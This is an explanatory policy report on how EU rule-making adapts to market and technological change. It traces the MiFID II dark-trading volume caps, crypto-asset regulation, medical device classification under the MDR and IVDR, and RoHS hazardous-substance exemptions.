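In March 2018, ESMA published the first results and the first suspensions began. A new kind of periodic auction then grew quickly. Traditional exchange auctions last several minutes and take place at scheduled times, such as the close of trading. The new ones, which ESMA calls frequent batch auctions, last about a tenth of a second and start whenever someone submits an order or the system finds a possible match.

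ESMA's *Call for Evidence on Periodic Auctions* (2019) found that periodic auctions' share of trading on EU venues rose from about 0.5% in January 2018 to 2.4% in August, then settled at around 1.7% after the first suspensions ended. The rise was much steeper in stocks affected by the cap. In stocks under suspension from March to September 2018, the auctions' share rose from less than 1% in January to 4.35% in July. In stocks that were never under suspension, it started below 0.5% and never exceeded 1.2%.

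Operators of these auctions did not need a waiver, because they published a price and volume once they had found a possible match. But some respondents told ESMA that 99.9% of orders were pegged to prices elsewhere and that 80% of orders traded at the midpoint. Such an auction does much the same job as a dark pool. Defenders said the auctions gave investors good prices and reduced the speed advantage of high-frequency traders. Only about a quarter of respondents thought avoiding the cap was the main reason for the auctions' growth. Traders kept using them after the suspensions ended, which supports the defenders to some extent.

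Other trades moved to systematic internalisers and to private deals outside venues. The Commission's 2017 amendment had stopped brokers from posing as internalisers but did not limit genuine ones. ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR Review Report* (2020) also concluded that traders had switched from the capped waivers to the waiver for large orders.

Lit trading, which the cap was meant to protect, fell from 68% of all EU share trading in January 2018 to 58% in February 2019, excluding auctions. ESMA concluded that the cap had moved dark trades elsewhere without increasing lit trading. The cap probably did not cause most of the decline, though, because lit trading also fell by seven percentage points in shares that were never suspended.

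Christian Voigt of Fidessa, a trading software company, wrote in Markets Media's *ESMA's periodic auction review gets positive response* that the auctions had already become popular in 2017, during the transition period. ESMA began gathering evidence on them in November 2018 and published an opinion on 4 October 2019, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA Opinion clarifies application of pre-trade transparency and price determination* (2019). In its June report, ESMA had already taken the view that an auction that accepts only pegged orders needs the reference price waiver, which would bring it under the cap. An operator could stay outside the cap by also accepting ordinary orders with a fixed price limit, even if few traders sent any, but ESMA promised to watch for this.

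### From two caps to one

MiFIR itself set the caps at 4% and 8%. Article 5 let the Commission set the method of calculation, through a technical standard that ESMA would draft, but not change the percentages. ESMA could therefore only recommend a change, which it did in July 2020. It had found that a suspension on one venue mostly sent dark trades to other venues, which then pushed the total over 8%. ESMA's monthly warnings that a share was close to a limit had not discouraged dark trading either. It proposed to abolish the 4% cap and, to compensate, lower the 8% cap to 7%.

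The Commission proposed *Regulation (EU) 2024/791* (2024) in November 2021, and the European Parliament and Council adopted it on 28 February 2024. It sets a single cap of 7%, which covers only the reference price waiver, and shortens suspensions from six months to three. It also changes the total used to calculate the percentage of dark trading, from trading "on all trading venues across the Union" to trading "in the Union". Read literally, the new total includes trades outside venues, so a 7% cap could allow more dark trading than it would have under the old total.

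The amendment entered into force on 28 March 2024, but the double cap stayed in place. The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the interpretation and implementation of the transitional provision* (2024) explained that the single cap needed different data and could not start until the Commission adopted a new version of the technical standard. The same was true of new rules on reporting transactions, on delayed publication of bond trades and on the quotes that internalisers must publish. When a law leaves its details to technical standards, an amendment by Parliament and the Council may not take full effect until those standards are updated.

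In this case the lower-level technical standard came after the single volume cap had started. ESMA's *Publication of the first single volume cap data* (2025) announced the first results for 9 October 2025 and reminded firms that the double cap no longer applied. ESMA appears to have followed the starting date in the 2024 regulation, 29 September 2025, without waiting for the revised standard. It had finished its draft of that standard in April 2025, but the Commission did not adopt it until 20 February 2026, and it reached the Official Journal on 1 June, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation on volume cap and the provision of information* (2026) reported.

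The first results under the new cap came about seven and a half years after the first suspensions, and the cap did not apply to auctions, internalisers or block trades. The 2024 regulation requires internalisers to publish quotes for larger orders than before, but it also lets them match orders of any size at the midpoint, the price that had drawn many investors to dark venues. It leaves ESMA to assess whether the cap should extend to other systems that take their prices from elsewhere.

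### Crypto-assets

MiFID II applies to "financial instruments", which it defines by a list that includes shares, bonds, fund units and derivatives. The list does not depend on how anyone records ownership, so a share registered on a blockchain can qualify. Bitcoin is harder to classify, because nobody issues it and it gives its owner no claim on anyone.

The question became pressing in 2017, when hundreds of companies raised money through initial coin offerings, selling newly created digital tokens to the public. In the summer of 2018, ESMA asked national authorities how they would classify six real tokens. Most thought the two tokens designed as investments could count as securities or other financial instruments, according to Mondaq's *ESMA initial coin offerings crypto assets*. They thought pure means of payment such as Bitcoin, which made up about half of the market by value, were unlikely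 to qualify.

CMS's *ESMA* (2019) reports that ESMA advised the Commission in January 2019 that authorities were struggling to interpret rules written without crypto-assets in mind. Most crypto-assets fell outside EU financial law altogether, according to RegTrax's *European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) Advice on Initial Coin Offerings*, while some rules could hinder the use of blockchains for assets within it. The definition was therefore too narrow for investors who bought unregulated tokens, and the duties attached to it were a poor fit for a company that wanted to trade ordinary bonds on a blockchain. For example, EU law required securities traded on a venue to be recorded with a central depository, an intermediary that a blockchain is supposed to make unnecessary.

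In September 2020 the Commission proposed a separate law for each problem. The pilot regime for distributed ledger technology (DLT), the family of systems that includes blockchains, has applied since 23 March 2023. It lets approved companies trade and settle tokenised securities with exemptions from some of the usual rules, provided the amounts stay below set limits. It also amended MiFID II to confirm that an instrument issued on a distributed ledger is still a financial instrument.

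The Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) covers many of the crypto-assets that MiFID II leaves out. Parliament and the Council adopted it on 31 May 2023. Its rules on stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a steady value, applied from 30 June 2024. The rest applied from 30 December 2024, about seven years after the boom in coin offerings. Firms still had to know which law applied to a given token, and MiCA required ESMA to publish guidelines on the boundary by 30 December 2024, according to ESMA's *Guidelines on the qualification of crypto assets as financial instruments* (2024).

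### What delegated acts could repair

| Change in the market | Publicly visible | Answer adopted | Answer applied | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks of internalisers | February 2017 | Delegated act, August 2017 | January 2018 | 11 months |
| Frequent batch auctions | 2017 | ESMA opinion, October 2019 | No change in the law | About 2 years |
| Trades diverted by the double cap | March 2018 | New regulation, February 2024 | October 2025 | 7½ years |
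| Initial coin offerings | 2017 | MiCA, May 2023 | December 2024 | About 7 years |

The delegated act was quick partly because the legislators had already decided that brokers who matched clients' orders should run authorised venues. The Commission only had to stop some of them from avoiding that decision, and both ESMA and Parliament's negotiators had asked for action. Nobody had made a comparable decision about Bitcoin. Whether to regulate it and which authority should supervise the companies that sell it were political questions, which the Commission could not settle using a power over technical elements.

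The double cap is a less excusable case. Removing its 4% limit was a technical correction that most respondents to ESMA's consultation supported, but it needed a new law because the legislators had put the number in MiFIR itself. The threshold above which a trade in an exchange-traded fund counts as large was in a technical standard. So when ESMA found that almost 90% of trading in these funds took place without pre-trade transparency, it could plan to raise the threshold from €1 million to €3 million without asking for a change to MiFIR.

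Setting a number in lower-level legislation does not guarantee that it can be changed quickly. The revised standard for the single cap took almost 14 months to get from ESMA's draft to the Official Journal, although Parliament and the Council had already settled the policy. Delegated acts also cannot easily create a new legal category. Many firms had registered as systematic internalisers only so that they could report trades on their clients' behalf, and so took on duties meant for dealers. The 2024 regulation had to create a separate status for them, the "designated publishing entity".

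The same regulation lets the Commission change the 7% figure by delegated act, taking account of yearly ESMA reports, the first due by 29 September 2027. This power covers only the percentage, so if ESMA concludes that the cap should apply to periodic auctions or internalisers, Parliament and the Council will have to amend MiFIR again.

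## Classification rules and grandfathering: the medical device regulations

Lawmakers can't name every medical device in the way that MiFIR named the two kinds of dark trading it capped. Sticking plasters, wheelchairs, pacemakers and some phone apps are all medical devices under EU law. The world market has an estimated two million kinds, according to a Commission proposal that the Council of the EU circulated in December 2025. The EU therefore uses general rules to sort devices into a few risk classes and attaches duties to each class. A new product has a class from the day it appears, but the class isn't always suitable.

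Parliament and the Council adopted two laws that follow this pattern on 5 April 2017. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers most devices, and the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR) covers tests on samples from the body, such as blood. Both replaced directives from the 1990s, partly in response to a scandal over a French company that had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The MDR was due to apply from 26 May 2020 and the IVDR from 26 May 2022.

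### Risk classes and notified bodies

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), known as the MDR, sets four classes of device, from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III (highest risk). A device's class depends on the purpose its manufacturer states for it and on features such as how long it stays in the body and whether it supplies energy. A wheelchair falls into class I and a pacemaker into class III. According to the Finnish medicines agency Fimea, software that drives another device takes that device's class, while independent software is classified on its own.

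Manufacturers of most class I devices check their own products, sign a declaration and start selling. For the higher classes, they need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess devices. Most are private companies that charge manufacturers. They audit the manufacturer's quality system, examine technical and clinical evidence, and return for regular inspections. Without the certificate, the manufacturer can't put the CE mark on the device or sell it in the EU.

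The IVDR uses classes A to D, and its change from the old law was larger. The 1998 directive on diagnostics listed the tests that needed assessment by a notified body, such as those for HIV, and let manufacturers certify almost all others themselves. About 8% of tests needed a notified body under the directive, and the Commission expected about 80% to need one under the IVDR's general rules.

Covid-19 showed the difference between classifying tests by list and classifying them by rule. The new virus was not on the directive's list, so in 2020 manufacturers could certify their own laboratory tests for it. The IVDR puts tests for life-threatening infections with a high risk of spreading into class D, and in 2022 the Commission treated Covid tests as class D without amending the regulation. But the IVDR did not apply until May 2022, after the worst of the pandemic.

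### Rule 11 and the mole app

Under the old medical device directive, from 1993, a phone app that estimates the risk of skin cancer from a photograph of a mole would have fallen into class I, the lowest class. The directive reserved its higher classes for diagnostic equipment that, for example, supplied energy to the body or monitored vital processes. Nobody outside the company would have had to examine the evidence for the app before people began to rely on it.

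Karoline Freeman and colleagues reviewed the research on six such apps in the *BMJ* in 2020. Two had CE marks, and the reviewers concluded that the process for awarding the marks did not protect the public adequately.

Rule 11 of the MDR puts the app into a higher class. Software that provides "information which is used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes" is in class IIa or higher. It is in IIb if the decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors bodily processes is in IIa or IIb, and all other software is in class I.

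The mole app informs a decision about diagnosis, so a notified body must assess it. Because a missed melanoma can kill, someone reading the rules literally could put the app in class III, the same class as pacemakers.

Hardly any diagnostic software stays in class I. *MDR Rule 11 software*, an analysis by the German consultancy Johner Institute, points out that almost any software for diagnosis, monitoring or treatment also provides information for decisions. Morrison Foerster's *Software as Medical Device in Europe* likewise expected a significant portion of stand-alone software to fall into classes IIa to III.

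The scope of Rule 11 has remained suitable as technology has changed. In January 2017, researchers at Stanford University reported in *Nature* that a neural network, a program that learns from examples, had classified photographs of skin cancers about as well as dermatologists. The EU adopted the MDR ten weeks later. Rule 11 is technology-neutral, so it covers such a network without mentioning AI.

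However, the rule covers too much low-risk software. An app that helps someone manage hay fever also informs treatment decisions, so it faces outside assessment even though a mistake would rarely do much harm. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) notes that most apps patients use to manage their own conditions have fallen into the higher classes.

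### Why certificates ran short

The MDR sent more devices to notified bodies and required every notified body to qualify again under stricter criteria. The first qualified in January 2019, 20 months after the law entered into force. About 20 had qualified by May 2021, when the MDR began to apply. By December 2025 there were 51 under the MDR and 19 under the IVDR.

The Commission published the most telling figures in January 2023, when it proposed a further extension. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the MDR and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. An application typically took 13 to 18 months. Meanwhile, certificates under the old directives were running out:

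| | Number |
|---|---|
| Old certificates expiring in 2023 | 4,311 |
| Old certificates expiring from January to May 2024 | 17,095 |
| Total to replace by 26 May 2024 | 21,406 |
| New certificates that notified bodies expected to have issued by then | about 7,000 |

At that rate, notified bodies would have issued about a third of the certificates needed. The comparison is rough, because one new certificate can replace several old ones and companies drop some products. Manufacturers also contributed to the shortage by applying for far fewer certificates than they were about to lose and by submitting many incomplete applications.

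### Four postponements

Parliament and the Council responded by changing the dates four times.

| Law | Proposed | Adopted | Effect | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2020/561 | 3 April 2020 | 23 April 2020 | The MDR applied from 26 May 2021, a year late | Covid-19 |
| Regulation 2022/112 | 14 October 2021 | 25 January 2022 | Older tests could stay on sale until May 2025, 2026 or 2027, depending on class | Covid-19 and too few notified bodies |
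| Regulation 2023/607 | 6 January 2023 | 15 March 2023 | Older devices could stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028 | Risk of shortages |
| Regulation 2024/1860 | 23 January 2024 | 13 June 2024 | Older tests could stay on sale until the end of 2027, 2028 or 2029 | Slow progress and risk of shortages |

The first amendment took 20 days to pass, and none took as long as five months. There was little opposition, and Parliament approved the 2022 law by 697 votes to six under its urgent procedure (Citeline, *IVDR Amending Proposal And New Transition Provisions Due To Be Formally Adopted*). Politicians have little choice but to extend a deadline that threatens hospital supplies. Before the 2023 extension, Parliament's health committee called a deferral "inevitable" and asked the Commission to link the new dates to risk (Citeline, *European Parliament Calls For Risk-Related Extensions Under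 MDR And IVDR*). The legislators did so, giving most implants and other class III devices until the end of 2027 and lower-risk devices a year longer.

To keep an older device on sale under the new extension, its manufacturer also had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and sign an agreement with one by 26 September 2024. Earlier extensions had given companies more time without requiring them to start the application process. That was probably a mistake, because a company that expects another extension has good reason to put off an expensive application.

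These laws all responded to a lack of assessors, not to a change in technology. They extended the MDR's transition period, which runs from May 2017 to December 2028, more than eleven and a half years. The Commission concluded in 2025 that the extensions had reduced the risk of device shortages but left the underlying problems unsolved.

### Does grandfathering freeze software?

Devices that remain on sale under the old rules are called legacy devices. The MDR's grandfathering clause, as written in 2017, covered only devices with a certificate from a notified body. The mole app was in class I and had no certificate, so its maker would have had to meet Rule 11 from the first day the MDR applied. In December 2019, five months before that day, the EU published a corrigendum, formally the correction of an error, which extended the clause to class I devices that were moving to a higher class.

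A legacy device loses its protection if the manufacturer significantly changes its design or intended purpose. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a body of national authorities chaired by the Commission, issued guidance on this condition in March 2020 and revised it in 2023. Correcting an error, installing a security update or adjusting the look of a screen is normally not significant. Adding a diagnostic function is significant, as is changing an algorithm in a way that affects the diagnosis.

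Critics say this rewards manufacturers for leaving software unimproved. Suppose the mole app's maker discovers in 2022 that the app misses too many cancers on dark skin, and retrains it on more varied photographs. Because the new version gives different diagnoses, the change is significant and the company needs a certificate before selling it. The old version can stay on sale without one until the end of 2028. A competitor with a better app in 2022 also has to wait for a certificate.

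Manufacturers do have an incentive to leave legacy software unchanged, but it is limited. They must still monitor legacy devices and report serious incidents under the MDR's rules, and authorities can act against dangerous devices. Manufacturers of certified apps also need their notified body's approval for substantial changes. Most makers of legacy devices have had an application under way since the 2023 conditions took effect, so leaving the software unchanged only delays the assessment.

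Nobody appears to have counted how many apps were left unchanged to keep their grandfathered status. The Commission's 2025 evaluation found that fewer innovative devices were available, but it attributed this to costs and slow procedures in general and didn't separate out the effect of grandfathering. The critics' case is strongest for diagnostic software, which makers could otherwise improve every few months. A hip implant may keep the same design for a decade, so its maker loses much less by waiting.

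### How the Commission used its updating powers

The MDR gave the Commission many powers to keep the law current. One concerned Annex XVI, a list of products that have no medical purpose but carry risks similar to those of medical devices, such as coloured contact lenses, skin fillers, hair-removal lasers and brain stimulators. The MDR would apply to them only once the Commission had adopted common specifications, which are binding technical requirements. The deadline was 26 May 2020, which the first postponement extended by a year. The Commission adopted the specifications on 1 December 2022 and they applied from 22 June 2023, so the listed products were outside the MDR for six years after it entered into force.

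On the same day in 2022, the Commission closed a gap in the classification rules. The rule for devices that send energy into the body covered only therapeutic devices, so a brain stimulator sold to improve concentration would have fallen into class I. The Commission moved such stimulators to class III with an implementing act.

The Commission used its delegated powers for smaller matters. Delegated Regulations 2023/502 and 2023/503 lengthened the interval between full reassessments of notified bodies to five years, which freed some of their staff to assess devices. Delegated Regulation 2023/2197 simplified the identification codes on contact lenses. These were sensible administrative changes, but none dealt with a new technology.

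The definition of nanomaterials, substances made of extremely small particles, is a clearer failure. Article 3 of the MDR allows the Commission to amend the definition by delegated act to reflect scientific progress. The Commission adopted a new general definition in a recommendation of June 2022 but did not update the MDR to match. In December 2025 it called the MDR's definition outdated and asked Parliament and the Council to replace it through new legislation, instead of using its own power to amend it.

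The MDR does not let the Commission amend the classification rules, including Rule 11, by delegated act. The Commission can use implementing acts to decide how the rules apply to a group of devices, or to move a group to another class on public health grounds. For software, the Commission and the national authorities relied on guidance instead.

The MDCG published its guidance on software, MDCG 2019-11, in October 2019. *Deciphering Rule 11*, by the law firm Bristows, says that many manufacturers had until then assumed the highest class would apply, and that the guidance appeared to soften the rule. The guidance used a grid from an international group of regulators, which combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the part the software plays in care. Software that only informs a doctor's decision can be in class IIa even when the patient's life is in danger. A mole app that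 only advises people to see a doctor would probably be in class IIa under the grid. A revision in June 2025 added examples and clarified how to treat software made of several modules.

Guidance could narrow the upper classes because Rule 11 leaves room for judgement about what a decision "may cause". It could do much less at the lower end, because the rule puts any software that informs a diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, and guidance cannot create an exception for minor conditions such as hay fever.

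### The December 2025 proposal

The Commission finished its evaluation of both regulations in December 2025. It found that they had made devices safer and manufacturers more transparent, but at high and often disproportionate cost. Notified bodies applied the rules differently and took unpredictable amounts of time, and the law had no special route for breakthrough devices.

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision. Notified bodies would examine fewer files for medium-risk devices and could carry out some audits remotely. Certificates would no longer automatically expire after five years. Some devices for rare conditions could stay on sale permanently under the old rules if an expert panel agreed. The proposal would also move AI-enabled devices out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime.

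The proposal would rewrite Rule 11 for software. The new wording, in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025), puts software in class I by default, with listed exceptions. These exceptions follow the international grid, so most of what is now guidance would become law. The table compares the two. Helping a doctor choose the next test is one example of what it means to "drive" care.

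| Patient's situation | What the software does | Current guidance | Proposed Rule 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Diagnoses or treats | III | III |
| Critical | Drives care | IIb | IIb |
| Critical | Informs care | IIa | IIa |
| Serious | Diagnoses or treats | IIb | IIb |
| Serious | Drives or informs care | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | Diagnoses or treats | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | Drives or informs care | IIa | I or IIa, depending on the reading |

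Only the last row could change. The draft puts software for a disease "in a non-serious situation" into class IIa without saying what the software must do. If this covers only software that itself diagnoses or treats, the hay fever app drops to class I. If it covers all software for non-serious conditions, the app stays in IIa, and almost no software falls in class I, the new starting point.

Lawyers disagree about whether the draft would lower the classes of medical software. Baker McKenzie expects it to do so for some software, which would then not need a notified body. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* argues that the change largely confirms what industry had already concluded, that almost all medical software is at least class IIa. The Commission's stated aim is to lower classes, which supports Baker McKenzie's reading, but the wording doesn't settle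 the question. Legislators could settle it by adding one phrase.

The new rule's scope is also uncertain. It would cover only software whose output "confers a clinical benefit", and Bristows' *A forensic dissection of revised classification Rule 11* asks whether this wording changes what the rule covers. Software outside the rule would fall into class I under another rule, so a company might have a reason to claim less for its product.

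Elsewhere the proposal replaces lists with definitions. The MDR lists familiar implants, such as sutures and dental fillings, that face lighter duties, and the Commission can add others by delegated act. Under the proposal, any device that meets a general definition of "well-established technology" would qualify. The Commission fairly calls this more flexible and future-proof, since a device could qualify without waiting to be added to a list. But companies and notified bodies would have to agree on which devices meet the definition. The new nanomaterials provision, by contrast, cites the June 2022 recommendation by number, so it could go out of date again when the Commission revises that text.

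The evidence behind the proposal comes largely from the companies that would benefit from it. Of 427 valid responses to the Commission's call for evidence, 260 came from companies and business associations and one from a consumer organisation. The Commission estimated savings of more than €3 billion a year but did no formal impact assessment, arguing that its simplification measures had no viable alternatives. That argument is hard to accept for Rule 11, because different wordings would let different apps reach patients without an outside check.

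Opposition has nevertheless been weak. The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), which advises the EU's legislators, welcomed the proposal in April by 191 votes to none, with four abstentions. Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the Council still had to agree on a common text, so in early December 2026 the 2017 version of Rule 11 remained the law.

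### Approving changes in advance

Better classification rules can't solve the problem of software updates. A notified body assesses one version of an app, and the company may want to release a better one a month later. The United States has dealt with this through predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them together with the device.

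A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the company will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. The FDA set out the idea in a discussion paper in April 2019. In February 2020 it approved an early plan for software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. Congress gave the plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI software in December 2024.

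The maker of the mole app could plan to retrain it twice a year on new photographs. The plan might require each new version to detect at least 90% of melanomas in a fixed set of test images, and at least 85% for every skin tone. If a new version detects 93% overall but only 82% on dark skin, the company can't release it under the plan. If the next version detects 94% overall and 88% on dark skin, the company can release it at once, without a new application.

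The EU proposal contains a shorter version of this idea. Where appropriate, a notified body and a manufacturer would agree on a plan, and the manufacturer could then make the planned changes without first informing the notified body. The clause covers all kinds of devices and sets no requirements for the plan's contents. That leaves room for unforeseen products, but each of the 51 notified bodies could develop its own idea of an acceptable plan, whereas the FDA has a single set of expectations. The evaluation had already criticised notified bodies for applying the existing rules differently.

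| Change in technology | Publicly visible | EU answer adopted | Answer applied | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic phone apps | July 2008 (Apple's App Store) | Rule 11, April 2017 | May 2021; end of 2028 for legacy apps | 13 to 20 years |
| Covid-19 tests | January 2020 | IVDR, already adopted in April 2017 | May 2022; end of 2027 for legacy tests | 2 to 8 years |
| AI devices that change after approval | April 2019 (FDA paper) | Proposed December 2025 | Not yet | More than 7½ years |

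The first starting date favors critics of the EU, since few diagnostic apps existed in 2008. The last row compares the EU with the FDA, which moved unusually early. The FDA had an advantage because it assesses devices itself and could try out a plan on one product before Congress acted.

A plan can also cover only foreseeable changes. A company can plan to retrain its mole app, but it could hardly have planned in 2019 to replace the app with a chatbot that discusses any symptom. The chatbot would have a new intended purpose and need a new assessment. A plan wouldn't help a legacy app that was in class I either, because its maker has no notified body's certificate to attach the plan to until the app passes its first full assessment.

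## Annex lists with expiry dates: the RoHS Directive

Parliament and the Council had to pass a new law each time they extended the deadlines for makers of older medical devices. Under the RoHS Directive, the EU's law on hazardous substances in electronics, permission to use a restricted substance expires on a set date. A company that wants to keep it has to apply for an extension and explain why it still has no good alternative.

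RoHS stands for "restriction of hazardous substances". Parliament and the Council adopted the first RoHS Directive in January 2003 and replaced it in June 2011 with the European Union's *Directive 2011/65/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011). The law is meant to protect the people who make and recycle electronics, and to keep poisons out of the environment when old equipment becomes waste.

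Annex II lists ten restricted substances or groups of substances, including lead, mercury and cadmium. Each may make up at most 0.1% of the weight of any single material in a product, or 0.01% for cadmium. A solder joint counts as a material of its own, so the limit on its lead is a percentage of the solder's weight, not the whole television's.

Annexes III and IV list exemptions for uses of the restricted substances that have no good substitute. Annex III applies to electronics in general, while Annex IV is for medical devices and for monitoring and control instruments. The entries are narrow, and one, for example, allowed up to 3.5 milligrams of mercury in fluorescent tubes of a certain diameter. The Commission can add, renew or delete entries by delegated act. It may grant an exemption only if at least one of these conditions holds: replacing the substance is technically impracticable,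 the substitutes are unreliable, or replacement would probably do more harm than good to health, safety and the environment. An exemption lasts up to five years, or up to seven for medical devices and instruments, and any company may rely on it, even if it did not apply for it.

### How a renewal works

A company that wants to renew an exemption must apply at least 18 months before it expires. There is no application fee, so the company only has to collect the evidence. The Commission informs the member states, publishes a summary and hires outside consultants. The consultants question the applicant, hold a public consultation and recommend a decision. The Commission then drafts a delegated directive, which goes through the usual comment and objection periods.

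Because the result is a directive, member states still have to write it into national law. Some have a national law that refers to the EU annexes, so it changes whenever they do. Of 15 governments that answered a survey for the European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 2011/65/EU* (2023), five had such a law. The other ten amended their own law for each change, which took two to twelve months.

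The Commission is supposed to decide whether to renew an exemption at least six months before it expires. If the Commission is late, the exemption stays valid until it decides. If it refuses, the exemption continues for another 12 to 18 months so that companies can adapt.

Suppose an exemption for lead in a sensor expires on 1 January 2030. The manufacturer applies for renewal on the last possible day, 1 July 2028, and the Commission eventually refuses.

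| Time the Commission takes | Refusal | Exemption ends |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months (the legal deadline) | July 2029 | July 2030 to January 2031 |
| 24 months (slightly under the average in 2022) | July 2030 | July 2031 to January 2032 |
| 7 years (as for fluorescent lamps) | July 2035 | July 2036 to January 2037 |

Even if the Commission refuses a renewal on time, the sensor can stay on sale for at least six months after the printed expiry date. An exemption ends on that date only if nobody applies to renew it.

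### Eighty directives and a growing queue

The European Commission has often used its power to amend the annexes, adopting around 80 delegated directives between 2012 and December 2022, most of them on exemptions. But a decision on a request took more than 24 months on average, and over 60 requests were still pending in December 2022. Companies and trade associations told the Commission that decisions had taken 12 to 18 months in 2006 and three years or more by 2020.

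Some renewal decisions took much longer. Companies applied in January 2020 to renew exemptions for lead in steel, according to the Commission's explanatory memorandum. The resulting directive (European Commission, 2025) appeared in the Official Journal in November 2025, nearly six years later. It gave one exemption 12 more months and renewed others for a short time.

The Commission runs this system with about one full-time official and €150,000 a year for studies, which is very little for rules that cover almost every electrical product sold in the EU. The law adds to the work by requiring a separate delegated directive for each change. The list of exemptions has also grown, from one page in 2003 to six in 2011 and 18 in 2022, although some of the exemptions had expired.

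Part of that growth reflects progress, because the Commission has split broad exemptions into narrower ones as substitutes appeared. But each narrower exemption needs its own file, often with different expiry dates for different types of equipment, so the queue has grown. Removing a narrow exemption also keeps less of the substance off the market than removing a broad one did.

### Phthalates: adding to the list of restricted substances

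Phthalates are chemicals that add flexibility to the plastics used in cable insulation and other products. The 2011 directive named three of them, which the EU already restricted in toys, as priorities for review. In March 2015, *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2015/863* added all three to Annex II, along with a fourth that manufacturers could have used to replace one of them.

The restriction applied from 22 July 2019, and from 22 July 2021 for medical devices and for monitoring and control instruments. The Commission allowed more than four years so that companies could find substitutes or apply for exemptions. Cables and spare parts for equipment already on the market stayed exempt, so owners could repair their machines instead of scrapping them.

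That was the only time between 2011 and the end of 2024 that the Commission added anything to Annex II. It began another review in 2015. Consultants studied seven substances or groups of substances and in 2021 recommended restricting two: a flame retardant used in circuit boards and a group of chlorinated chemicals used in cable insulation. The Commission dropped the plan on 10 December 2024, according to GreenSoft, a compliance software company. BIVDA, a British trade association for diagnostics companies, had understood that the Commission preferred to deal with both under REACH, the EU's general law on chemicals. That is a defensible reason to drop the plan, but the Commission took almost ten years to decide.

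### Mercury lamps after the arrival of LEDs

Mercury vapour in a fluorescent lamp gives off ultraviolet light, and a coating inside the glass turns this into visible light. The exemption for mercury in ordinary fluorescent lamps was due to expire on 21 July 2016. The Commission received two renewal applications, one in December 2014 and the other in January 2015, six days before the deadline for applying.

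By then, LED lamps, which need no mercury, were replacing fluorescent ones. According to Agence Europe's *New rules to end derogatory use of mercury in most lamps*, the Commission concluded in assessments from 2016 onwards that safe mercury-free alternatives were widely available. But it refused the applications only in December 2021, seven years after the first one arrived. In the meantime, one applicant had updated its request with new information.

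The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2022/276* (2022) ended the exemption for compact lamps on 24 February 2023. Its *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2022/284* (2022) ended the exemption for straight tubes on the same date, except for the most common sizes, which were allowed until 24 August 2023. The longest renewal the law permits, five years from July 2016, would have run out in July 2021 unless companies had applied again. Because the Commission had not made a decision by then, companies kept the exemption for about two years longer.

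The delay had less effect on compact lamps than these dates suggest, because separate energy efficiency rules stopped manufacturers from putting many of them on the market after 1 September 2021. Straight tubes probably account for more of the harm. The Commission estimated that its decisions on mercury lamps would avoid the use of nearly three tonnes of mercury, according to a press release in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Clean and circular electronics*. Without the delay, some of that saving could have come years earlier.

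The European Commission did grant a request to renew the exemption for one group of lamps with no ready replacement. It set the renewal at three years so that it would soon have to look at the alternatives again.

### Parliament's veto on cadmium in televisions

Quantum dots are crystals a few millionths of a millimetre across. In a television, they convert blue light from LEDs into pure red and green, which improves the colours. The early ones contained cadmium, a toxic metal that can cause cancer. The exemption that allowed this use was due to expire on 1 July 2014.

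A company applied to renew the exemption in December 2012, and a second application followed in May 2013 for a narrower exemption covering displays. In April 2014 the consultants advised against an exemption for lighting, because no such products existed to assess. For displays they recommended an exemption until June 2017, because cadmium-free alternatives were still in the final stages of research. Despite this advice, on 30 January 2015 the Commission kept the exemption for lighting until June 2017 and gave displays until June 2018, reasoning that cadmium quantum dots saved energy and that cadmium-free ones were "not yet technically available".

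Televisions with cadmium-free quantum dots were in the shops within months. *Motion for a resolution* (Eickhout, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) pointed out that a leading manufacturer was selling a whole line of them in Germany, Britain and Belgium. The MEPs could find no television with cadmium quantum dots still on the EU market. They also complained that the Commission had accepted the second application five months after the deadline.

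The Council did not plan to object to the delegated act, as the Council of the European Union's *Intention not to raise objection to a delegated act* (2015) recorded in April. Parliament objected on 20 May 2015, by 618 votes to 33 with 28 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Exemption for cadmium in illumination and display lighting applications* (2015). The act is one of very few that Parliament has blocked.

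But cadmium quantum dots remained legal after the veto. Parliament had blocked a decision to renew the exemption until a set date, and the old exemption, though past its own end date, stays valid until the Commission makes a decision on renewal. The motion acknowledged this. Display Daily's *European Parliament Rejects Cadmium QDs* reports that QD Vision, which made cadmium quantum dots, said its products still complied with the law.

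In July 2015 the Commission promised a new assessment, which consultants at the Oeko-Institut carried out. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive* (2017) exempted cadmium quantum dots in displays again, this time for two years. It left out general lighting, so Parliament won on that point. For displays, the Commission repeated its 2015 argument that cadmium quantum dots had a positive overall effect because they used less energy. Eickhout and colleagues had cited energy labels on which a cadmium-free television used less power than a cadmium model of the same size.

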